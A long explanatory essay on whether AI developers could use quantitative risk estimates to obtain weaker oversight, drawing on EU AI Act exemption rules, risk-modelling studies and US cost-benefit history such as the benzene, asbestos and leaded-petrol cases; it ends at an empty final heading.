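# Can AI developers use quantitative risk assessment to argue for weaker oversight?

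## What a risk number is and where it enters a safety decision

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating in numbers how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have written such numbers into their rules since the 1980s, and in many industries the regulated firm supplies the estimate, or most of the evidence behind it. Developers of the most capable AI models now also assess their own products, usually under a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. A firm that assesses its own product knows it better than anyone else does, but also saves money if the estimate is low.

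The European Union's AI Act lets a developer argue that its model's risk is low and ask for a lighter requirement. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model has extra duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains that when the developer notifies the Commission, it may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The article doesn't require a number, but a developer might argue that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten thousand a year. How much weight that estimate should get depends on how the developer arrived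 at it.

### How an assessment produces a number

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international standard on product safety and a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who broke risk down into what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

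To assess a risk, an analyst defines a harm precisely enough to count it, traces the steps that could lead to it, such as deciding to attack, obtaining the materials, making the weapon work and escaping detection, and gives each step a probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three terms: how often someone starts the sequence, the chance that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. They estimate the risk without AI and again with it, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. Data on harm from AI are scarce, so experts supply most of the inputs, giving a range for each one. A computer then draws values from those ranges many thousands of times (Monte Carlo simulation), which produces a spread of results instead of a single figure.

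Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did a calculation of this kind for one scenario, in which a lone attacker deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people today could engineer a suitable virus, that very few of them would want to, and that the annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.15%. This corresponds to about 2,000 expected deaths a year, which is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If AI systems enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and could also help plan the attack, Righetti estimates that the probability would rise to about 1% a year and the expected deaths to 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000.

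That result depends partly on Righetti's decision to double the rate at which people without specialist training would attempt an attack. The doubling reflects a judgement that an easier attack would tempt more people, rather than a measurement. Without it, the published central values give an annual probability roughly 40% lower.

Righetti's figures also leave out safeguards. The next step is to subtract their effect, which can change the answer a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% assuming that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that AI companies stopped users from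 tricking models into giving forbidden help and that the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. Safeguards remove most of the risk in that forecast, so the result depends heavily on whether they would work as well as the experts supposed.

In the last step, the firm compares the estimate with a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity is not allowed or needs more safeguards. For example, US aviation rules set a limit of one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. If the estimate is above the threshold, the firm adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

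### One disputed assumption

Suppose a regulator requires a safeguard when expected deaths exceed 500 a year, and an accident would kill a million people. If the annual probability of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year and the developer must add a safeguard, but if the probability is 1 in 10,000, the toll is 100 and the developer doesn't have to add one.

Suppose further that both sides agree that a capable attacker makes a serious attempt about once in ten years, and that one attempt in ten would succeed if the model helped. They disagree only about how often an attacker could get that help despite the model's filters. The regulator's staff think one time in ten, and the developer thinks one time in a hundred. This tenfold difference accounts for the whole gap between 1,000 deaths and 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would not settle the disagreement,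 because that outcome is 99% likely if the regulator's staff are right and 99.9% likely if the developer is.

The figure of 500 only illustrates the arithmetic. Real thresholds for accidents that kill many people at once are far stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the estimate, because both estimates would fail by these standards and there would be no need to argue about the filters.

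Cost-benefit analysis uses the same estimate to weigh a rule's benefits against its costs, usually in money, and judge whether to adopt it. This requires a dollar value for each death avoided, which US agencies call the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. At that value, a safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth $14.2 billion a year if the risk were expected to cause 1,000 deaths a year, and $1.42 billion if it were expected to cause 100.

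A safeguard that costs $5 billion a year therefore passes on the regulator's estimate and fails on the developer's, as it did with the threshold. At other costs, the two methods can give different results. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year, it pays for itself even on the developer's estimate, although the threshold would not require it. At $20 billion it fails the cost-benefit test even on the regulator's estimate, although the threshold would still require it. A firm that faces a cost-benefit test can dispute both the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it.

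Some regulators combine the methods. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable regardless of cost, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits AI at all, because uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to put a price on.

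### Which risk, and which threshold

Two honest assessments of one model can give very different numbers if they measure different things. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses after accounting for its safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a baseline, and there is no fixed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

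The choice of baseline can determine the reported risk. If a rival has already released a model that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, a second developer with an equally capable model could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, and a third could do the same the year after. Under the experts' 1.25% forecast, the yearly chance of an epidemic would still be about four times what it was before any of the models existed.

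There are still decent reasons to use marginal risk. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues prefer the marginal measure for such harms, provided someone defines the baseline clearly. They also recognize that using competitors' future models as the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

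Instead of estimating risk directly, a developer may use a capability threshold, which is a stated level of what an AI model can do that triggers safeguards. Most safety frameworks work this way, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they differ in how they define their tiers and in how much room they leave between a test result and the threshold. Developers use capability thresholds because they can test whether a model helps novices with a laboratory protocol much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an epidemic. But nobody knows how much risk the threshold permits. Touzet and colleagues use capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate and object to treating them as the output, because the scores leave out how many attackers there are and what those attackers want.

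Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold to help decide where to set the capability threshold, then rely mostly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. This doesn't settle who should choose the acceptable level of risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) think regulators should choose it through a democratic process, as in aviation. They wrote that in early 2025, AI developers were setting that level implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a way most outsiders could not understand.

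### Who has to make the case

Suppose the threshold is still 500 deaths, but nobody can narrow the estimated toll further than somewhere between 100 and 1,000. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, which is the rule on whether the developer must show that something is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. The safeguard stays if the burden is on the developer and goes if it is on the regulator.

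Article 52 requires a developer seeking the exemption to demonstrate that its model poses no systemic risk. If it cannot, the European Commission must reject its arguments, and the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act. A developer that wants such a designation lifted must wait at least six months before asking and must give new, detailed reasons.

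A regulator can also make a safeguard a minimum requirement that applies regardless of the firm's own risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all of them combine fixed guarantees against certain events with probabilistic estimates for the rest.

### Four decisions a number can sway

A risk or cost estimate can affect whether a regulator makes a rule. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 requires a rule's benefits to justify its costs, and the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* says five presidents' administrations generally respected it. But *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Shapiro 2025) describes formal instructions to agencies to ignore benefit-cost analysis in certain circumstances.

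An estimate can also determine how strict a rule is. For instance, bank supervisors let some banks use their own statistical models of their risks, called internal models, to calculate their capital requirements. A capital requirement is the share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, so that losses fall on them first.

Whether a rule applies to a given firm, which is the question in Article 52, and whether the firm has complied are separate decisions. If the law sets a risk threshold and lets the company choose its safeguards, the company's own risk estimate becomes the main evidence that it has complied. A developer might offer its risk report, a published assessment of its models' risks and its reasons for continuing, and the regulator might ask for an external review of that report by people outside the company. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the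 subjectivity of risk estimation to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility", and that regulators may need to make their own estimates to check the companies' figures.

When a government writes a rule for a whole industry, rival firms, campaigners and academics can usually challenge the risk figures in public. Decisions about exemptions and compliance tend to involve one firm and one regulator, and the firm may hold much of the evidence.

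Arguing down oversight means using an estimate to obtain a weaker requirement that the estimate does not justify, in any of the four decisions. The estimate may be too low. It may also be a reasonable guess that officials treat as more certain than it is, or an accurate figure for marginal risk when the decision depends on absolute risk. The definition does not require bad faith, because an analyst who sincerely trusts the company's filters can produce the same result as one who deliberately understates the risk.

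If a developer can prove that its low risk estimate is correct and gets lighter duties as a result, oversight is working properly. Some models are close to harmless, and the effort spent on safeguarding them would do more good elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can be too restrictive when companies consider only what could happen and not how likely it is.

When the decision is made, the two cases can look alike, because in both a party presents a low number that it benefits from. They differ in the evidence for that number. A developer would have good evidence for the estimate of 100 deaths if it had let outsiders attack its filters for months and shown that they got through one time in a hundred. A developer that relied only on its own engineers' confidence would be arguing for a weaker safeguard without adequate evidence.

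## Three views of what quantification does to oversight

Lawyers and economists have argued since the 1980s about whether rules get weaker when regulators must quantify risks and costs. Some think they almost always do, because of who holds the data and who has to prove the case. Others think the method is sound, and that firms gained from it largely because their critics refused to use it. Some people now take a more radical position on AI, arguing that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough for the figure to justify any policy.

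### The case that numbers favour the firm

The critics object to formal cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts convert every effect into dollars and compare the totals. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, and Frank Ackerman, an economist, charge that it "promotes a deregulatory agenda under the cover of scientific objectivity" (quoted in Farber 2009, *Rethinking the Role of Cost-benefit Analysis*). They accept that weighing costs against benefits, in the everyday sense, is an essential part of policymaking, as they wrote in their 2004 book *Priceless*.

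Driesen (2006), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?*, made the charge testable. Driesen calls cost-benefit analysis neutral if it does not push rules in one generally predictable direction, and tests this by comparing the rule after the analysis with the rule the agency had proposed under the other criteria in its statute. Driesen concludes that the analysis has almost always weakened environmental, health and safety rules. Driesen also points out that regulated industries generally support the method and environmental groups generally oppose it, and that lawyers on both sides have long experience of the results. This is weaker evidence, since either side could be wrong about its own interests.

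The critics' explanation has several parts, and most of them would work even if nobody lied.

Costs are easier to count than harms prevented. An agency that wants filters on smokestacks can find out from the market what filters cost. To value the illness the filters prevent, it must estimate how many people would have fallen ill and then put a price on each case. Estimates of the number of cases are often based on tests on animals or data from people who received much larger doses. Driesen cites findings that cost estimates for some kinds of pollution-control equipment are accurate to within 30%, whereas estimates of a risk can vary by a factor of 100,000 or more.

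Many harms never get a number. The law professor Amy Sinden studied the major rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made over 13 years. Sinden (2021) told a Harvard seminar that in 80% of the analyses, the agency could not quantify whole categories of benefits that it had called important, significant or substantial. An effect without a number adds nothing to the total. If a rule costs $1 billion and prevents $700 million worth of asthma, plus an unknown amount of cancer, it appears to lose $300 million even if the cancer matters more than the asthma. Officials can still adopt such a rule, but Sinden says that agencies hesitate to propose one unless they can defend it on the numbers alone.

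The firm also supplies much of the data on costs, which are easier to count than benefits. A company that expects to pay for a rule has a reason to project high costs, because a high projection may defeat the rule. Analysts often inflate the estimate further by pricing only existing equipment and leaving out the cheaper methods that firms find once they have to comply. Driesen reports that cost estimates usually prove too high. An AI developer would have the same advantage in estimating risk, because it runs most of the tests on its own model and sees how customers use it.

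Quantitative analysis also takes time, and a firm can gain from the delay even when the analysis ends up supporting the rule. According to Sinden, industry lobbyists in the 1970s expected that a duty to do cost-benefit analysis would at least tie up the agencies and delay their rules. If a safeguard would cost a developer $5 billion a year, delaying it for two more years of study saves the developer $10 billion. If the safeguard would have prevented 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same delay adds 2,000 expected deaths. AI developers replace their models often, so a long review of one model could end after customers have moved on to the next.

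Delay and missing data matter most when the regulator has the burden of proof. Sinden traces the modern form of the requirement to conservative economists who wanted the government to show that a rule would maximize the net benefit to society before issuing it. Farber describes the effect on American chemical regulation as of 2009. For each chemical, the government had to produce the toxicity data, prove a significant risk and then justify the remedy. Every gap in the evidence helped the manufacturer, so it had little reason to fill any. Sinden calls the burden on agencies "often insurmountable". But this problem comes more from the law than from quantification. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act puts the burden on the developer, so a gap in the evidence counts against the company.

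Finally, critics argue that quantification limits who can join the argument. A risk assessment contains many choices that the data do not settle. Driesen cites a US National Academy of Sciences count of 50 places where an analyst working from limited data has to make a policy decision. The analyst usually makes these decisions by using standard assumptions, and senior officials often look only at the final figure.

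Some of these choices are moral ones. Economists discount future benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million. If a rule would prevent a death 30 years from now, that benefit is worth $5.9 million today when discounted at 3% a year, and $1.9 million at 7%. Any citizen might have a view on how much a later death should count, but few will find the question when it appears as a percentage in a technical appendix.

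Treating equal risks as equally urgent is another such choice. *Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman, 2002) compares a day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old legal limit. Each carries roughly the same risk of death, a little under one in a million. Most people would still want the government to deal with the water first, because the arsenic, unlike skiing, is a risk nobody chose.

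Other choices look purely statistical, such as whether to use the most probable estimate of harm or the average. Suppose a chemical will most probably kill 10 people a year but has a one-in-ten chance of killing 10,000. The average toll is about 1,000. Farber reports that until at least 1991 the White House budget office considered only the most probable estimate, with the stated aim of limiting EPA rules. Farber says no economic principle supports this. The choice matters a great deal for AI, where most of the expected harm may come from unlikely events.

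Sinden wants agencies to return to the methods Congress wrote into most environmental statutes. Under a feasibility standard, for example, the agency first finds that a pollutant does significant harm, usually without quantifying it, and then requires the largest reduction the industry can achieve and afford. The agency doesn't have to price illness and death, but it still needs the industry's own data on what it can afford.

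### The case that numbers discipline both sides

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis expect it to save more lives for the same money and to make officials reveal their assumptions. Heinzerling and Ackerman reject both claims. They describe a study in which moving money from the most expensive life-saving measures to the cheapest would save as many as 60,000 more American lives a year at no extra cost, but they reply that such comparisons include many rules that never existed. One table they reprint lists pollution controls at paper mills that cost up to $99 billion per year of life saved, and the government had never proposed any of them. Cass Sunstein, a law professor and Driesen's main opponent, argues that people of any politics can support cost-benefit analysis because it makes some rules stricter and others looser.

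Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore accept much of the critics' history but draw a different lesson from it. In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), the book that Farber reviews, they argue that opponents of regulation distorted the method while those who wanted more protection stayed away. When the Clinton administration revised the government's approach in the 1990s, environmental groups took no part because they objected to the method in principle and lacked economic expertise. That left the technical choices to others, including White House staff who, in Farber's account, remained hostile to regulation.

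On this view, the biases are errors by the standards of economics itself, so anyone who learns the method can expose them. For instance, some analysts counted the new risks a rule might create but not the other risks it happened to reduce. Revesz and Livermore point out that catalytic converters, which clean up car exhaust, also prevent about 25,000 deaths a year from carbon monoxide poisoning, a side effect worth $150 billion a year at $6 million a life. The White House budget office later told agencies to count both kinds of side effect.

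Another error was the claim that a rule causes one death for every $15 million it costs, because it makes people poorer and poorer people die younger. The studies behind this claim showed only that wealth and health are correlated. Farber notes that, by the same arithmetic, the $10 trillion American households lost in the 2008 financial crisis should have caused about 670,000 deaths.

Figures can also help people who want stricter rules. An EPA study that Farber cites estimated the benefits of American air pollution rules between 1970 and 1990 at about $1 trillion a year, against costs of about $25 billion. Campaigners can answer the complaint that regulation wastes money better by quoting those totals than by saying that clean air is beyond price.

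Farber finds the history convincing and supports the proposed reforms, but doesn't expect much from them. Better analysis would still leave the government to prove its case one chemical at a time, and Farber prefers the European Union's approach, which requires companies to supply safety data. Farber also sees little evidence in the record that the government has applied this theoretically neutral method neutrally. One reason may be that the test usually works in one direction. If it blocks rules whose costs exceed their benefits but never requires an agency to act when the benefits are larger, even perfect analysis can only reduce regulation. Revesz and Livermore propose safeguards against too little regulation, and Farber suggests further ways to force agencies to act.

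Several AI safety groups have taken up the argument that protection requires numerical risk estimates, and they are making it to companies. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that whenever a developer sets a capability threshold, it accepts some level of risk, knowingly or not. In a typical dispute SaferAI describes, one person says that a set of safeguards is too weak because more than a million people could die. Another puts the chance of that at 5% and, when asked, says that 5% is acceptable. Their disagreement had seemed to be about the safeguards, but it was also about how much risk to take.

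SaferAI wants each developer to publish a risk threshold and derive its capability thresholds and safeguards from it. Otherwise, SaferAI says, outsiders have "nothing to pushback against", and competition gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. SaferAI also thinks a regulator could impose a risk level more easily than a list of capabilities and safeguards, which would soon be out of date. It cites nuclear power as a precedent. The first risk estimates there were poor, but making them led experts to publish their methods, and outside criticism then improved both the estimates and the reactors.

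Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examined the frameworks of five developers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. None of the five developers stated how much risk it would accept after safeguards or how it planned to quantify that risk. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated percentage, but they do not accept ignorance as a reason to leave a risk out.

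They also expect critics to attack any number a company publishes, and say this is largely the purpose of publishing it. They think companies avoid publishing one because an honest figure would frighten investors and policymakers. They already believe that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they have their own reasons to expect the numbers to count against the companies.

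The complaint still applied in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), five of nine leading developers had published safety frameworks, but their thresholds were rarely quantitative, so the public could do little to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework got the best grade, a B-minus, but the index recommended replacing its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The agreement between these groups is only partly independent, because the index took its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI, although the index's own reviewers did the grading.

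People who think quantification strengthens oversight mainly argue that a company can reinterpret a word more easily than a figure. A developer that calls a risk "low" can keep doing so after its filters fail a test, because it never said how often the filters had to work. Suppose it had instead published a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, along with the filter failure rate it assumed. If outsiders then got through the filters ten times as often as assumed, anyone could redo the calculation. This works only if the company publishes the steps as well as the result. A figure published without the steps is no easier to check than the word "low", but it sounds more scientific.

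SaferAI's demand can also be reconciled with Driesen's findings. In the American rules that Driesen and Sinden describe, the government has to produce the number. SaferAI and Collman et al. would require the developer to produce it, so uncertainty would no longer protect the firm.

### The case against using the probabilities at all

All of this assumes that the number is meaningful. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are not meaningful enough to guide public policy. They start by observing that stating a probability does not make it credible. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

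They then ask how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. A car insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can count small asteroid impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no reliable theory, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement. In a 2022 tournament that gave participants months to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among participants with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

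A good track record does not show whose estimate of a rare risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a standard scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that real estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up the subject. A track record may also fail to expose estimates that are too low, though they do not dwell on this. The scoring rule heavily penalizes a forecaster who gave almost no chance to something that then happens, but for a rare catastrophe that penalty may never come, or may come too late to matter.

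Their other argument is that a government cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is still a guess. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

A developer's claim that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe is open to the same objection as a campaigner's claim of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor still treat the two differently, putting the burden of evidence on whoever wants the restriction. They say low estimates would need equal scrutiny if restrictive policies ever rested on them. They don't discuss a developer that uses a low estimate to escape a rule already in force. They accept that such forecasts may help companies make their own decisions, but a forecast becomes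 part of public policy when a company gives it to a regulator.

One reader objected, in a comment below the essay, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. SaferAI's argument also poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government that declines to restrict AI has also accepted some level of risk, whether or not it states one. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that stating the level would not make it better founded.

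Their later paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects cost-benefit analysis built on AI risk probabilities, and adds that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits society gives up when a policy restricts AI. It favours resilience, meaning steps that limit damage whatever its source, and measures that produce better evidence, such as monitoring how people misuse AI. Their May 2026 paper for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that precaution is sometimes justified, but says restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. It also says people on both sides of the AI debate support transparency requirements and auditing. These measures would make a developer's risk estimate easier to check, even if the government never acted on it.

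### Where they part

Evidence could at least narrow much of the disagreement, including over whether firms skew their estimates in their own favor when a requirement depends on them. Sinden, SaferAI, and Collman and colleagues expect that they do. Revesz and Livermore agree, at least about cost projections, but believe that a competent reviewer can correct for it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry instead about bias from people who fear AI. Researchers could compare firms' estimates with later outcomes, or with estimates from people who have nothing at stake, and check whether the gap grows once money depends on the answer. If it didn't, the case for giving a developer's estimate real weight would be much stronger.

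People also disagree about whether analysts systematically undercount harms. Driesen, Sinden, and Revesz and Livermore all think they do for environmental rules, but differ over whether better economics would fix the problem. AI may not fit this pattern as well. A developer knows what a filter costs, but the main loss from a strict rule may be the medical or scientific advances that a delayed model would have brought, which are as hard to count as a prevented epidemic. Estimates of the rule's benefits and drawbacks would then both have large gaps, and a developer that supplied the figures would have good reason to estimate the lost advances high and the harm from an epidemic low.

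It is harder to say whether anyone can estimate the risk of rare catastrophes, and the answer may depend on the decision. An assessment can show which safeguard matters most without giving a reliable estimate of the total risk. But a developer asking for an exemption needs a much more precise estimate of that total than an engineer looking for the weakest filter. If no one can be that precise, Sinden would disregard the developer's low figure, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor, but they would disagree about what to do next. Sinden thinks governments should prevent harm before all the data are in, while Narayanan and Kapoor would require only safeguards that make sense even if the risk is negligible.

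The remaining dispute is about whether institutions can correct the bias. Revesz and Livermore's argument depends on their being able to. The change in how agencies count side effects supports that argument, but Sinden's account of the Clinton reforms weakens it. The 1993 order directed agencies to consider effects they could not quantify and to ask who gains and who loses from a rule, but the White House office that reviews rules gradually went back to strictly comparing dollar totals. AI developers face less outside checking than those agencies did. The Future of Life Institute found that almost none of the nine companies gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. If that continues, critics will be able to dispute a developer's published risk figure but will lack the data they would need to show that it is wrong.

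## Environmental rules: did cost-benefit analysis weaken them?

American environmental and workplace rules offer a long record for testing the critics' claim, because federal agencies have had to quantify risks, costs or both since about 1980. Nobody can make the same rule both with and without the analysis, so the evidence consists of individual cases and a few systematic counts. The analysis can make a rule less strict, or it can delay a rule for years without changing how strict it is.

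### Benzene: the same limit, nine years later

Benzene, a solvent that also occurs in petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, cut the limit on average benzene levels in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA presumed as a matter of policy that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued, and an appeals court struck down the new limit.

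The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). According to the lead opinion, OSHA had to show that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing limit before tightening that limit. In the opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA didn't have to be certain, but after this ruling it could hardly show that a risk was significant without a quantitative risk assessment.

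When OSHA did a quantitative risk assessment for benzene, the result supported the limit it had already chosen. In 1987 it estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 per 1,000 at 1 part per million. It set the limit at 1 part per million, as it had in 1978. The Supreme Court had given one in a thousand as an example of a risk that could be considered significant. The estimated risk was about 95 times that high under the old limit and still about ten times that high under the new one.

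*Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene* (Nicholson and Landrigan, 1989) estimated that exposures above the stricter limit during those nine years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The ruling explains only part of the delay, because OSHA scientists had published a risk estimate by 1982 and the agency took another five years to act. But the employers benefited from the government bearing the burden of proof, even though the risk estimates, once calculated, supported the stricter limit.

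The benzene ruling required OSHA to estimate the risk but not to weigh it against the cost. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety law requires the most protection feasible and does not require a cost-benefit test. The White House imposed the general requirement that agencies do cost-benefit analysis.

### White House review

President Reagan created that duty in February 1981 with Executive Order 12291. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence* (Livermore, 2014) describes the process. An agency planning a rule with large economic effects had to analyse the rule's costs and benefits and send the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House budget office. The agency could not publish its proposal until OIRA had finished its review, so OIRA had something close to a veto. President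 Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept this basic structure and is still in force.

Shapiro and Schroeder point out in *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis* that almost all federal environmental, health and safety statutes reject a cost-benefit test for deciding how strict a rule should be. An agency may therefore choose the strictest feasible limit, as Congress told it to, and then have to defend that limit to OIRA reviewers who want to know whether the benefits exceed the costs. Executive Order 12866 makes an exception where a statute requires another approach, but OIRA still sees the rule first.

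Anyone can ask OIRA for a meeting about a rule it is reviewing, but businesses do so most often. *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (Steinzor, Patoka and Goodwin, 2011) examined the records of 1,080 meetings over about ten years. Representatives of regulated industries made up 65% of the outside participants and public interest groups 12%. OIRA changed 84% of the rules it reviewed from EPA, compared with 65% of those from other agencies. These figures don't show whether industry got the changes it wanted, since a change can make a rule clearer or stricter as well as weaker. Driesen's study found that changes nearly always weakened the rule, but it covered only 25 rules.

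Livermore thinks this picture of White House control is incomplete, because the agencies wrote much of the method that OIRA applies. EPA, which has far more economists than OIRA, paid for outside research, published guidelines and developed ways to value things that nobody buys or sells. Agencies also adopted the value of a statistical life, which raised the estimated benefits of preventing deaths roughly tenfold compared with earlier methods. Once these choices became standard, they gave agencies what Livermore calls a safe harbor, because OIRA could not easily reject an analysis that followed them.

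### Asbestos and leaded petrol

In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA ordered a phased ban on most products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 cancer deaths, or 148 after discounting later ones. The estimated cost was between $450 million and $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per death avoided.

Asbestos companies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) an appeals court used the agency's own figures to rule against it. The judges considered each product separately. Banning asbestos pipe would cost between $128 million and $227 million and save three lives, or at least $43 million per life. The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over 13 years, more than twice as many people as EPA expected to save in that time by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

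Many economists would agree with the court about the pipe, but the court threw out nearly the whole ban, including the part covering brakes, where EPA expected most of the benefits. The judges objected that EPA had not studied whether cars would stop as safely with substitute brake materials. They also found that EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk, as the chemicals law then required. EPA had calculated benefits only up to 2000 and treated later ones as unquantified. The court said that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not make up for a large gap between quantified costs and benefits.

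EPA barely used this power again until Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The new law removed the least-burdensome test and required the agency to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. In 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The 1991 ruling therefore did more damage than the delay over benzene, though much of that damage was due to the statute, which put the burden of proof on EPA.

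Leaded petrol is the standard counterexample to these cases. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to make engines run better. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead, but an analysis by EPA's economists supported tightening them. Their report, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher et al., 1985), estimated that a much stricter limit would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, mainly from healthier children and lower car maintenance costs. Including the effect of lead on adults' blood pressure raised the benefits to about $7.8 billion. EPA cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1.

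Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2004), in *Applying Cost-Benefit Analysis to Past Decisions*, accept that the 1985 analysis helped, but say that supporters of the method leave out EPA's earlier rules. In the 1970s, EPA adopted rules that removed about 80% of the lead from petrol, acting as a precaution without a precise estimate of the harm. A national health survey that happened to be under way at the time recorded a sharp fall in children's blood lead as the lead came out of petrol. Economists needed this evidence for the 1985 analysis, and it would not have existed if EPA had waited for a favourable cost-benefit analysis before making the first and larger cut.

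Both accounts of leaded petrol are convincing. Cost-benefit analysis can justify a much stricter rule, and it did so in 1985 under a president who had introduced it partly to reduce regulation. But it works best when the harm is already well measured, and agencies often first have to decide before then.

### Would the method have blocked past successes?

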